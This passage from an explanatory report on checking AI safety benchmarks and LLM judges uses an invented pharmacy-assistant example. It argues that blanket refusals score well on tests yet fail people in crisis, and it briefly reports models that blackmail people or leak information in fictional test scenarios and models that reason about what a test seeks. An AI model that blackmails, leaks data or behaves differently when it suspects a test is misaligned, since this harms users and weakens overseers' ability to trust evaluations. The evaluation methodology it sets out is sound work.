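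Wang and colleagues found much better agreement between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, which used 50 forbidden requests with each of three published jailbreak templates. Both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. To make sure the agreement didn't just reflect differences in academic knowledge, they removed the part of each ranking that they could predict from MMLU and GPQA, two tests of that knowledge. The remaining rank correlation across 19 models was +0.72, on a scale where +1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

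The 95 per cent interval for the +0.72 correlation runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Wang and colleagues calculated it by resampling whole companies rather than single models, because models from the same company tend to resemble each other, and only eight companies were represented. The correlation leaves out two models that could not complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have run from −0.22 to +0.90. Both tests used OpenAI models as judges, though switching to other judges changed little. Wang and colleagues planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory. They interpret the correlation as evidence that the two tests measure overlapping things, and state that it is not evidence of general safety. The interval is so wide that even the degree of overlap is uncertain.

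Wang and colleagues also found that comparing only a few models can be misleading. Across seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A pharmacy that compares four or five candidate models should therefore treat a striking agreement or disagreement between benchmarks as a reason to test more models.

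### Difference from general capability

A safety score may simply measure how capable a model is. A 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues showed that apparent progress on safety benchmarks can be hard to separate from progress in general capability, so a developer could claim to have made a model safer when it had only made it more capable. The paper popularised the term *safetywashing* for this problem.

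A deployer can check what a safety score measures by comparing it with a capability score across several models. If the capability score predicts the safety score almost perfectly, the safety score adds little information. Wang and colleagues found that the result can depend on the formula used to compute the safety score. Across 20 models, the correlation between MMLU, a knowledge test, and R-Judge was +0.71 when they scored R-Judge by the average of sensitivity and specificity, but only +0.16 when they used specificity alone. Knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks but only +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Among the first 21 models, those with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but this relation weakened when Wang and colleagues added newer models.

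A strong correlation with capability is not always a fault. A model that knows more about medicines should state fewer wrong doses, which prevents real injuries. The pharmacy should therefore expect its dose score to correlate somewhat with scores on a general pharmacology exam. It should worry if the correlation is so close that the dose score would fail to detect a well-informed assistant that states a dangerous dose when a customer insists.

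A model can also score as safe because it is not capable enough to do harm. AgentHarm counts an agent's failed attempt at a harmful task as a safe result. Llama-3.1-8B, at the top of the AgentHarm column, is small and had one of the lowest GPQA scores, so some of its lead may come from failed attempts. If a deployer replaced it with a more capable model that was equally willing to attempt harmful tasks, the deployer's agents could start completing them. Recording refusals and failed attempts separately would show this risk in advance.

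### Scores for trivial systems

The easiest check is to test a system known to be unsafe. If it scores well, the score reflects something other than safety.

Wang and colleagues did this on paper for R-Judge. Its standard score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time would have an F1 of 0.690 on R-Judge. It would catch every unsafe record, so its sensitivity would be 1, and its precision would be 52.7 per cent, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The model o3-mini recognised 97 per cent of the safe records but scored only 0.702.

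The program scores so well because F1 doesn't directly count safe records that are correctly identified. Youden's J does count them, and the program's J is 0. Statisticians already knew about this weakness of F1, but R-Judge shows that it can change a real ranking.

The pharmacy chain could build a few dummy assistants in an afternoon. One might refuse everything, another might answer every question with "ask your pharmacist", and a third might paste in the leaflet. The first two would get a perfect score on the chain's main scenario, which confirms that the chain needs the separate score for refusals. If the leaflet-pasting program does well on both scores, the chain might consider deploying it instead.

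### Why refusal rates mislead

Many safety tests score a model by the share of requests it refuses, so a dummy model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Anthropic argues in its November guidance that a safety evaluation should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. A refusal can make harm less likely, more likely or neither, depending on who made the request.

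Anthropic's main example is a conversation about suicide or self-harm. A model that refuses every question on the subject scores well on a refusal test, but it offers no support and does not direct anyone to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's conclusion: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

An invented test for the pharmacy shows how this can reverse a ranking. Of its 100 messages about overdoses, 40 are from people asking how to take a fatal one, and 60 are from people who have taken too many tablets by mistake or are frightened by suicidal thoughts. One assistant refuses all 100, so its refusal rate is 100 per cent. Another withholds the information in the 40 dangerous cases and gives urgent advice in the other 60, so its rate is 40 per cent. Ranking by refusal rate puts the first assistant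 ahead, although it refuses to help the 60 people who need urgent advice.

The remedy is to decide the right response for each kind of message and to count both harmful help and needless refusals. Anthropic recommends this in its November guidance and its advice on wellbeing evaluations. Its self-harm tests sort requests into clearly concerning ones, harmless ones (such as questions about suicide prevention research) and ambiguous ones (such as fiction). The pharmacy should report the two error rates separately because they have different consequences in its risk model. If the rates were averaged, an assistant could offset dangerous answers by refusing less often.

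Anthropic has a commercial reason to make this argument, because it sells a chatbot and customers dislike refusals. The argument is still right, and the pharmacy's own risk model supports it, since refusals alone caused two injuries a month in the earlier example.

### Predicting an observed outcome

A score can pass all these checks and still have little to do with what happens after launch. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. A deployer can test this directly by picking an observable outcome and checking whether it is better for systems with better scores.

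The pharmacy chain can't use injuries for this, because there are too few of them. If a new version of the assistant cut injuries from one a month to one every two months, the chain would need about four years of records for each version to be reasonably sure of the improvement. It needs to measure something closer to the assistant, such as how often pharmacists reviewing real conversations find dangerous advice. That rate is still a proxy for injuries, but it comes from real customers.

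OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models respect warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although many people expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, but a deployer with a fixed tolerance for failures needs the failure rate, which the test got wrong.

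Biology is a rare case where researchers tested a proxy for capability against what people could do. Developers worry that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They can't wait to observe the harm, so they rely largely on tests of what the models know and can explain. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that such tests make the danger plausible but are not strong evidence that an amateur could succeed. The tests arguably miss the physical difficulties of laboratory work, and Epoch AI thinks studies of people doing that work are probably needed to settle the matter.

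In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave some of 153 novices access to language models from mid-2025 and compared them with the rest, who had no access. Of the novices with access, 5.2 per cent completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. It would therefore have been wrong to predict from the models' knowledge of biology that novices would now succeed in large numbers.

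The trial is weaker evidence that the models made no difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. A rough 95 per cent interval for the models' effect then runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the trial can't rule out that they doubled the success rate. The task was so hard that almost everyone failed, which makes differences between the groups hard to detect, as they are on a safety test that almost every model passes.

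The trial also cannot show what novices could do with models from 2026. Later models contain more knowledge and can complete longer tasks, and people have had more practice using them. A developer that cited the trial as evidence that its newest model was harmless would be applying one system's result to another. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with the new model to find out what novices could do with it.

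Newer evidence comes from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The report describes a 16-hour exercise that included work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that part, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' answers and the graders' estimates are also opinions about what people could have done without the model, whereas Hong and colleagues had a group of people who actually tried.

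## Labelling a sample by hand and measuring the judge's errors

The pharmacy chain has test prompts that match its dose scenario and a judge that labels the assistant's answers, but it doesn't know how often the judge is wrong. Pharmacists therefore label some of the same answers by hand, and the chain compares this calibration set with the judge's labels. If a pharmacist mislabels an answer that the judge labelled correctly, the comparison will count it as the judge's error, so the labelling deserves more care than the arithmetic that follows.

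### Deciding what counts as a failure

The chain defines a failure as a dose above the leaflet maximum, but some answers are hard to classify under that definition. If the assistant recommends two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every three hours, each dose is within the single-dose limit, but sixteen tablets a day is twice the daily maximum. Another answer might state a wrong dose and then tell the customer to check the leaflet. The chain has to write down how to label such cases, and it can decide by considering the harm each answer could cause. Sixteen tablets a day can injure someone, so the first answer counts as a failure.

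Research teams label similar cases differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,600 human labels on responses to harmful requests and counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. The test in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) was whether the response gave "operationally useful" harmful content. A judge could do well by one of these definitions and badly by the other, so a deployer can't use a judge's error rates from a study that defined failure differently.

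The first draft of a definition usually needs a trial. VERA-MH, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health, is an automated test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations. The judge's ratings matched theirs 60 per cent of the time on how validating and collaborative the chatbot was, but only 41 per cent on how well it asked about suicide risk. The clinicians also agreed poorly with one another, so the judge was only part of the problem. The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them in a set flow. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that this helped raise agreement between the judge and clinicians to at least 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

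The pharmacy could run a smaller trial in which two pharmacists label 50 answers, discuss every disagreement and revise the definition. They should then leave those 50 answers out of the calibration set, because the labels are no longer independent after the discussion.

### Drawing the sample

The answers have to come from the assistant that the chain will deploy, because a judge can perform well on one system and poorly on another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH's judge against clinicians on conversations with three chatbots. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the gap is too large for a deployer to assume that a judge that does well on one product will do well on another.

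A purely random sample wastes the pharmacists' time when failures are rare. If 2.5 per cent of answers are failures, labelling 400 answers will turn up about ten failures. The chain should oversample answers that are likely to be failures and record how heavily it oversampled them.

Suppose the engineers run the assistant on 4,000 dose questions, and the judge flags 200 answers and passes 3,800. The pharmacists label all 200 flagged answers and a random 380 of the passed answers. Each of those 380 represents ten passed answers, so it gets a weight of ten. The table shows the (invented) results.

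| | Answers labelled | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures in all 4,000 | Estimated acceptable answers in all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 200 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 120 |
| Judge passes | 380 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 3,780 |
| Total | 580 | 82 | | 100 | 3,900 |

The judge's sensitivity is 80 per cent (80 of 100) and its specificity is about 97 per cent (3,780 of 3,900). The failure rate is 2.5 per cent, half the flagged rate of 5 per cent. If the chain calculated these rates from the 580 labelled answers without the weights, it would get a sensitivity of 98 per cent (80 of 82) and a specificity of 76 per cent (378 of 498). It would wrongly conclude that the judge misses almost no failures and often raises false alarms.

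The sensitivity estimate of 80 per cent depends on two missed failures, and another random sample of 380 could easily have contained none, or five. A 95 per cent interval for the number of failures among the 3,800 passed answers runs from about 2 to 72, which gives a sensitivity between 53 and 97 per cent. The specificity is much more certain because the pharmacists saw many acceptable answers. To narrow the range for sensitivity, they could label more of the passed answers, or concentrate on suspicious ones, such as those that a different judge flags. If they concentrated on suspicious answers, they would need to weight those answers separately.

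Some testers label only what a judge has already flagged. Schwinn and colleagues screened model responses with the judge StrongREJECT and labelled only those it rated harmful, because nearly all the others were refusals or irrelevant text. This is an efficient way to study false alarms, but it can't measure how many failures a judge misses, because labellers never saw the harmful responses that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

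### Who labels, and what they see

Labellers should not see the judge's verdict, because a pharmacist who knows that the judge passed an answer will probably look less hard for a mistake in it. For the same reason, the chain should shuffle the flagged and passed answers together. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for measuring how much language models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It also hid from its experts which model had written each response, so that their opinion of a company could not affect their scores.

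At least two people should label the same answers, because you can't tell from one person's labels how much they depend on who does the labelling. A pharmacist who spends a minute on each answer needs about ten hours to label 580. Whole conversations take far longer. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that a human evaluator needs 24 to 36 minutes for one customer-service call. If labelling everything twice would take too long, two people can split the sample and overlap on part of it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, began with 194 responses, and both annotators labelled 45 of them.

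The chain also needs a rule for combining several labels into one reference label. Bentley and colleagues had three of their six clinicians rate each conversation and used the rating that at least two of them chose. All three agreed on 75 per cent of the 450 ratings, and all three differed on only one. The pharmacy could have a third pharmacist decide whenever the first two disagree.

### Measuring agreement

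The percentage of answers on which two labellers agree is a poor measure when failures are rare, because two people who call nearly everything acceptable will agree nearly all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own overall rate of failures. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

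In an example from Zhou and colleagues, both labellers are language models. One marked 21 of 250 responses unsafe and the other marked 19, and they agreed on 95.2 per cent. They would have agreed on 85.3 per cent by chance, so kappa is 0.099 / 0.147, or 0.67. These counts mean that they agreed on only 14 of the 26 responses that at least one of them marked unsafe. Agreement between two judges is also no evidence that either is right, since they may make the same mistakes.

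*Krippendorff's alpha*, the measure behind the VERA-MH figures, is similar but allows more than two labellers. For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters. The version that Jin and colleagues use falls if one rater consistently scores higher than another, even when both rank the responses in the same order.

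No threshold for agreement between labellers is right for every purpose. Bentley and colleagues treated an alpha of 0.70 as reliable, which is a common convention. Kappa also depends on how rare failures are, so a sample with extra failures will usually produce a higher kappa than everyday traffic, even with the same labellers. The level of agreement between labellers limits what the chain can learn about its judge. If two careful pharmacists disagree about one failure in five, nobody can tell whether a judge that disagrees with them equally often is making mistakes.

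### Disagreement about whose harm counts

Labellers disagree because someone was careless, the definition is unclear, or they have different ideas of what is harmful. More training fixes carelessness, and a better definition fixes vagueness. The calibration should preserve real differences of opinion, especially those between groups of labellers, because they are information.

Suppose the assistant tells customers not to exceed "4 g in 24 hours". The pharmacists label this acceptable because it is correct, but several customers label it a failure because they can't tell how many tablets it means. If two pharmacists and one customer vote on every answer, the pharmacists will outvote the customer whenever they disagree like this, and the calibration set will show no problem. The chain should calculate a separate failure rate from each group's labels and decide openly which to use. There is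 a strong case for using the customers' labels here, since misreading even a correct answer can injure them. The pharmacists should judge whether a dose exceeds the leaflet maximum.

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) had five people rate the same 36 chatbot replies on several scales and give a short reason for each rating. To preserve disagreement, the researchers showed their judge all five ratings and reasons as examples instead of one consensus label. Agreement among the raters depended heavily on the question, with an alpha of 0.94 for inappropriate communication, 0.79 for harm and only 0.59 for how human the chatbot seemed. The researchers did not compare groups of raters, which would take many more than five people.

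Labels also depend on what labellers know about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had professionals in those fields write profiles of people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge then rated the same answers for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile. The answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable people. For people of medium vulnerability, the health scores dropped by about one point and the financial scores hardly changed.

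Both sets of ratings came from a language model, OpenAI's o3, which the researchers did not formally validate against human labels. The judge might lower scores too much whenever a profile mentions hardship. But a profile alone did not lower scores, since those for people with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly. The direction of the result is plausible, but the two-point drop is a weak guide to how human experts would score the answers.

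The pharmacy has the same problem with customers whose kidneys are damaged. A labeller who sees only the question and answer will pass a leaflet dose that could harm these customers. Adding detail to the test questions may not be enough, because Kempermann and colleagues found that the gap remained even when users' questions included up to five facts about themselves. The chain could instead attach a short customer profile to some of the answers and have pharmacists label those answers with and without the profile. The difference would show how much harm the chain's leaflet-based definition misses.

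### Errors on each kind of failure

A judge with an overall sensitivity of 80 per cent can catch nearly all failures of one kind and miss most of another. Suppose that, of the 80 failures the pharmacy's judge caught, 75 were single doses that were too large and 5 were doses too close together. Both failures it missed in the labelled sample were also doses too close together, and after weighting they represent 20 failures. The judge then catches all 75 of the large doses but only 5 of the 25 doses that were too close together, presumably because it would have to add up a day's tablets to notice them.

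This matters as soon as the engineers change the assistant. If they eliminated the large doses but the number of answers with doses too close together rose to 100, the failure rate would still be 2.5 per cent. But the judge would catch only 20 of those failures, so with the same 120 false alarms, the flagged rate would fall from 5 to 3.5 per cent and the chain would think the assistant had improved. The chain should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each harm category in its risk model, and for any kind of failure the judge seems likely to miss. The figure of 5 in 25 depends on two labelled misses, so the pharmacists would need to look for more answers of that kind before relying on it.

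Singh and colleagues found that the gap between human and AI judges' scores for automated telephone agents varied widely by category. Trained annotators and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 conversations about retail orders and telecoms faults. On turn efficiency, the human scores were between 76 and 97 per cent of the judges' scores. On two safety measures, the human scores were between three and six times the judges' for telecoms calls, but at most 1.8 times the judges' for retail calls. Testing the judges only on efficiency, or only on retail calls, would have made their scores seem much closer to the human scores than they were.

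Researchers at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software, wrote the paper. They compared averages over sets of conversations, so the figures can't be used to tell which conversations the judges got wrong. The human scores in each comparison came from one of the three annotators, although the other two gave broadly similar safety scores. The result is still useful because GPT-5 is neither small nor especially old.

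A judge's errors can also vary by language. Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, as a judge on 185 responses, oversampling unsafe ones. The human annotator did not see the judge's labels. Kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.86 overall, 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed the two. All the human labels came from one annotator, but agreement in each language was high enough that a pharmacy with Chinese-speaking customers would have reason to try the judge.

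### Why high accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all answers that a judge labels correctly. When failures are rare, it is almost useless for judging whether a judge can find them. The pharmacy's judge correctly labels 80 failures and 3,780 acceptable answers, so its accuracy is 96.5 per cent. A program that passed every answer without reading it would have a sensitivity of zero, but its accuracy would be 97.5 per cent because only 2.5 per cent of answers are failures.

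Precision, the share of a judge's flags that are correct, also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses to HarmBench prompts. The annotators judged about 45 per cent of the responses harmful. The sensitivities in the table are Gao's, and the other figures follow from the published precision, sensitivity and accuracy.

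| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2, 13 billion parameters) | 97% | 84% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 87% | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 17% | 99% | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 6% | 99% | 0.05 | 3% |

The four judges flag between 3 and 53 per cent of the same responses. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision, with 94 per cent of its flags correct, but it misses five out of every six harmful responses. The classifier's precision would fall from 84 per cent to about 14 per cent on the pharmacy's answers, where only 2.5 per cent are failures, if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Sensitivity and specificity are better figures to record because they don't change just because failures become rarer.

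These results are weak evidence against prompted judges in general, because all three prompted models are small and date from 2024, and Gao did not tune their instructions. The classifier had an advantage because researchers had assembled this set of responses to validate it. Gao also found that harmless framing around a response can sway a judge, particularly a prompted one.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

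A judge can rank responses in roughly the right order and still be far off about how bad they are. Jin and colleagues asked three experts in chemical and biological safety to score, from 0 to 100, how well a model resisted a persistent attacker in 50 conversations and how useful 50 responses would be to someone planning harm. The experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm.

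The judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the items much as the experts did. Its rank correlations with the experts' average were 0.777 for resistance and 0.627 for harm. But its scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs on resistance and 18.4 points higher on harm. The intraclass correlation between judge and experts, which takes such gaps into account, was only about 0.51 on each scale.

The judge scored both resistance and harm higher than the experts did. A higher resistance score means a safer model and a higher harm score means a more dangerous response, so the judge made models look too safe on the first scale and too dangerous on the second. Its average resistance score for the conversations was 82.5, while the experts' average was 58.7. A deployer that required an average of at least 80 would have accepted these results, even though the experts' average was about 21 points below that threshold.

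Subtracting 23.8 from every resistance score would not correct the judge's errors, because the gap varied with the judge's label. It was 17 points on conversations labelled safe, 31 on borderline ones and 40 on unsafe ones. The last figure comes from only eight conversations, but the pattern is worrying for a deployer because the judge inflated scores most where resistance was weakest. Jin and colleagues sensibly use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

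The choice of judge can also affect how models rank. Jin and colleagues had five other judges rescore some of the responses. The new rankings of the 12 models had a correlation of 0.988 with the originals on resistance, but 0.776 on harm. On average, GPT-4o-mini gave responses from OpenAI's GPT models harm scores 7.9 points higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for other companies' models. The average harm scores of all 12 models were within 8.6 points of one another, so a 7.9-point bias could change their order.

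In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, some judges also failed at ranking. Yu, Xing and colleagues gave models a mix of sound and misleading documents over several turns of conversation and tested whether the models' final advice was dangerous. The two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.66. The table compares three judges with the human labels on 194 responses.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Share called dangerous | Overstatement | Share of safe responses flagged |
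|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.12 | 41% | 2.8 times | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.14 | 55% | 3.7 times | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.38 | 32% | 2.1 times | 24% |
| Human labels | | 15% | | |

The judges tended to flag safe answers that discussed a danger, even when the answers advised against it. A pharmacy's assistant should routinely discuss dangers, so a judge with this fault would penalise it for warning customers about liver damage. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter judges ranked models in an order that had a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking.

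These errors also made a harmless instruction look dangerous. According to the smallest judge, telling Mistral-7B to reconcile conflicting documents before answering raised its rate of dangerous advice from 18 to 57 per cent, but the human labels showed a change from 6 to 5 per cent. An engineer who relied on that judge would have dropped the instruction. The judges are small and old, and Yu, Xing and colleagues call their work a qualitative diagnosis because of these errors. They found this mistake by checking their main claims against human labels.

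### How far published error rates carry over

Published error rates for a single judge can differ greatly between studies. Llama Guard 3 did well in the comparison by Wan and colleagues described earlier, and the HarmBench classifier scored very well in Gao's. Schwinn and colleagues tested both, along with two other judges, and concluded that the four were on average only slightly better than a coin toss.

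Both results can be right because the two studies labelled very different responses. Wan and colleagues labelled every response to two attacks, and most were easy to recognise as acceptable. Schwinn and colleagues used five attack methods on four models, kept only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, and balanced harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in their set, so the set was difficult by design. A judge that scores near 50 per cent on it could still be right about most everyday responses. All four judges also predate the newest models by about two years.

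Their study does expose a problem for testers who try each request many times. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge considers most harmful. Every extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the pharmacy asked each question 20 times and failed any question for which the judge flagged at least one answer. If the judge's specificity were 97 per cent and its false alarms were independent, a flawless assistant would fail about 46 per cent of the questions. The pharmacists would then have to label whole sets of 20 answers, because error rates for single answers would not apply directly.

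Bentley and colleagues had better results with newer judges, trained raters and a definition refined in earlier trials. The clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading, and agreement among them was 0.77. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and three other judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.77 and 0.82. GPT-4o was too severe in 6.6 per cent of comparable ratings and too lenient in another 6.6 per cent. Each judge gave nearly the same ratings across five runs, though a judge can also repeat its mistakes consistently.

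The study has some weaknesses. Spring Health employed all the authors and all six clinicians. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at an average of only 2.9 out of 5. The results appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *JMIR AI*, but nobody outside the company has yet repeated them on the updated version.

Even in this favourable case, the judges caught only 77 to 85 per cent of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most serious category, "high potential for harm". A deployer worried about suicide would care most about these serious failures, but the agreement of 0.81 covers every category, including the many ratings of good or merely clumsy behaviour.

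## Correcting the measured failure rate

The pharmacy chain next runs its judge on 2,000 answers that the assistant gave to real dose questions on the website. The judge flags 120 of them, or 6 per cent. The pharmacists have also built a larger calibration set of 100 failing and 200 acceptable answers, which they chose without looking at the judge's labels. On this set the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. (All the pharmacy's figures are invented.) The earlier sensitivity of 0.80 was based on only two missed failures, so a fall to 0.70 is not very surprising.

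A deployer who knows roughly how often the judge misses failures and raises false alarms can estimate the actual failure rate from the flagged rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let F be the unknown number of failures among the 2,000 answers. The judge flags 70 per cent of them, and it also flags 3 per cent of the 2,000 − F acceptable answers by mistake. Together these make up the 120 flags:

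0.70 × F + 0.03 × (2,000 − F) = 120

Solving this gives F = 60 / 0.67, or about 90 failures, which is 4.5 per cent of the answers. The table shows the estimated counts.

| | Failures | Acceptable answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 63 | 57 | 120 |
| Judge passes | 27 | 1,853 | 1,880 |
| Total | 90 | 1,910 | 2,000 |

Nearly half the flags are false alarms. The same reasoning works for any judge:

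flagged rate = sensitivity × failure rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − failure rate)

Rearranging it gives the correction:

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the flags that the judge would raise if every answer were acceptable. The denominator is Youden's J statistic. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

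Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model judges. They simulated a judge that recognised 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 reference labels. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while those around the corrected score contained it about 95 per cent of the time. They count a correct answer, not a failure, as a "positive", so their sensitivity is the pharmacy's specificity and vice versa.

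### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples, so the 4.5 per cent is uncertain for three reasons. The *delta method* combines them. It treats the formula as a straight line close to the estimate, so each input contributes its own variance multiplied by the square of a slope, which is how far the result moves when that input moves a little. Write f for the failure rate, p for the flagged rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. The slopes are 1/J for the flagged rate, (1 − f)/J for specificity and −f/J for sensitivity, so

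variance of f = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + f² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the judge labelled, m₀ is the number of acceptable answers in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of failing answers in that set. The table shows the calculation of the part in square brackets for the pharmacy.

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate, from 2,000 answers | 0.000028 | 17% |
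| Specificity, from 200 acceptable answers | 0.000133 | 80% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 failing answers | 0.000004 | 3% |

The contributions add up to 0.000165. Taking the square root and dividing by 0.67 gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 8.2 per cent. The chain tolerates a failure rate of 2 per cent, so on this evidence the assistant's true rate could be well below the limit or about four times as high. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same error rates to build a formal test against such a limit, which is relevant to setting the pass mark.

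If the pharmacists label 1,000 acceptable answers instead of 200, and specificity stays at 0.97, the interval narrows to about 2.2 to 6.7 per cent. It would hardly narrow if they labelled 1,000 failing answers but still only 200 acceptable ones (0.8 to 8.2 per cent), or if the judge were run on a million answers (1.1 to 7.9 per cent).

Specificity matters so much because failures are rare. About 95 per cent of the answers are acceptable, so a small mistake about how often the judge flags acceptable answers affects nearly the whole sample, whereas a mistake about sensitivity affects only the few failures. If the true specificity were 0.96, one point lower, the estimate would drop from 4.5 to 3.0 per cent, while lowering the sensitivity by ten points would only raise it to 5.3 per cent. An error in the assumed specificity outweighs an equal error in the assumed sensitivity by (1 − f)/f, where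 f is the failure rate. For the pharmacy, this is about 21 to 1. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*.

People who build a calibration set for this correction should spend most of their time on acceptable answers, though they tend to hunt for failures because those are scarce and more interesting to read. For the pharmacy, variance is lowest with about eight acceptable labels for each failing one. A simpler rule from Lee and colleagues, which assumes a more accurate judge, gives about five.

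The delta method is also unreliable when a rate is close to 0 or 1 and the sample is small. Lee and colleagues' version of the interval adds imaginary results to the data: one right and one wrong verdict in each half of the calibration set, and about two flagged and two passed answers in the main sample. With 200 acceptable labels, the pharmacy's interval runs from 0 to 7.9 per cent, so practically every flag could be a false alarm. With 1,000 labels the adjustment changes little, and the interval is 2.3 to 6.8 per cent.

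With so few labels, correction can even move the estimate further from the true rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 4.5 per cent. The raw rate of 6 per cent is then about 1.5 points too high, and over repeated samples of 2,000 answers the raw rate would have a root-mean-square error of about 1.6 points. The corrected rate's error would be 1.9 points with 200 acceptable labels and 1.1 with 1,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that the corrected estimate can have the larger mean squared error. But the corrected rate's interval does reflect its uncertainty, while the usual interval for the raw rate, 5.0 to 7.0 per cent, is too narrow to include the true value.

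### A correction in a real agent test

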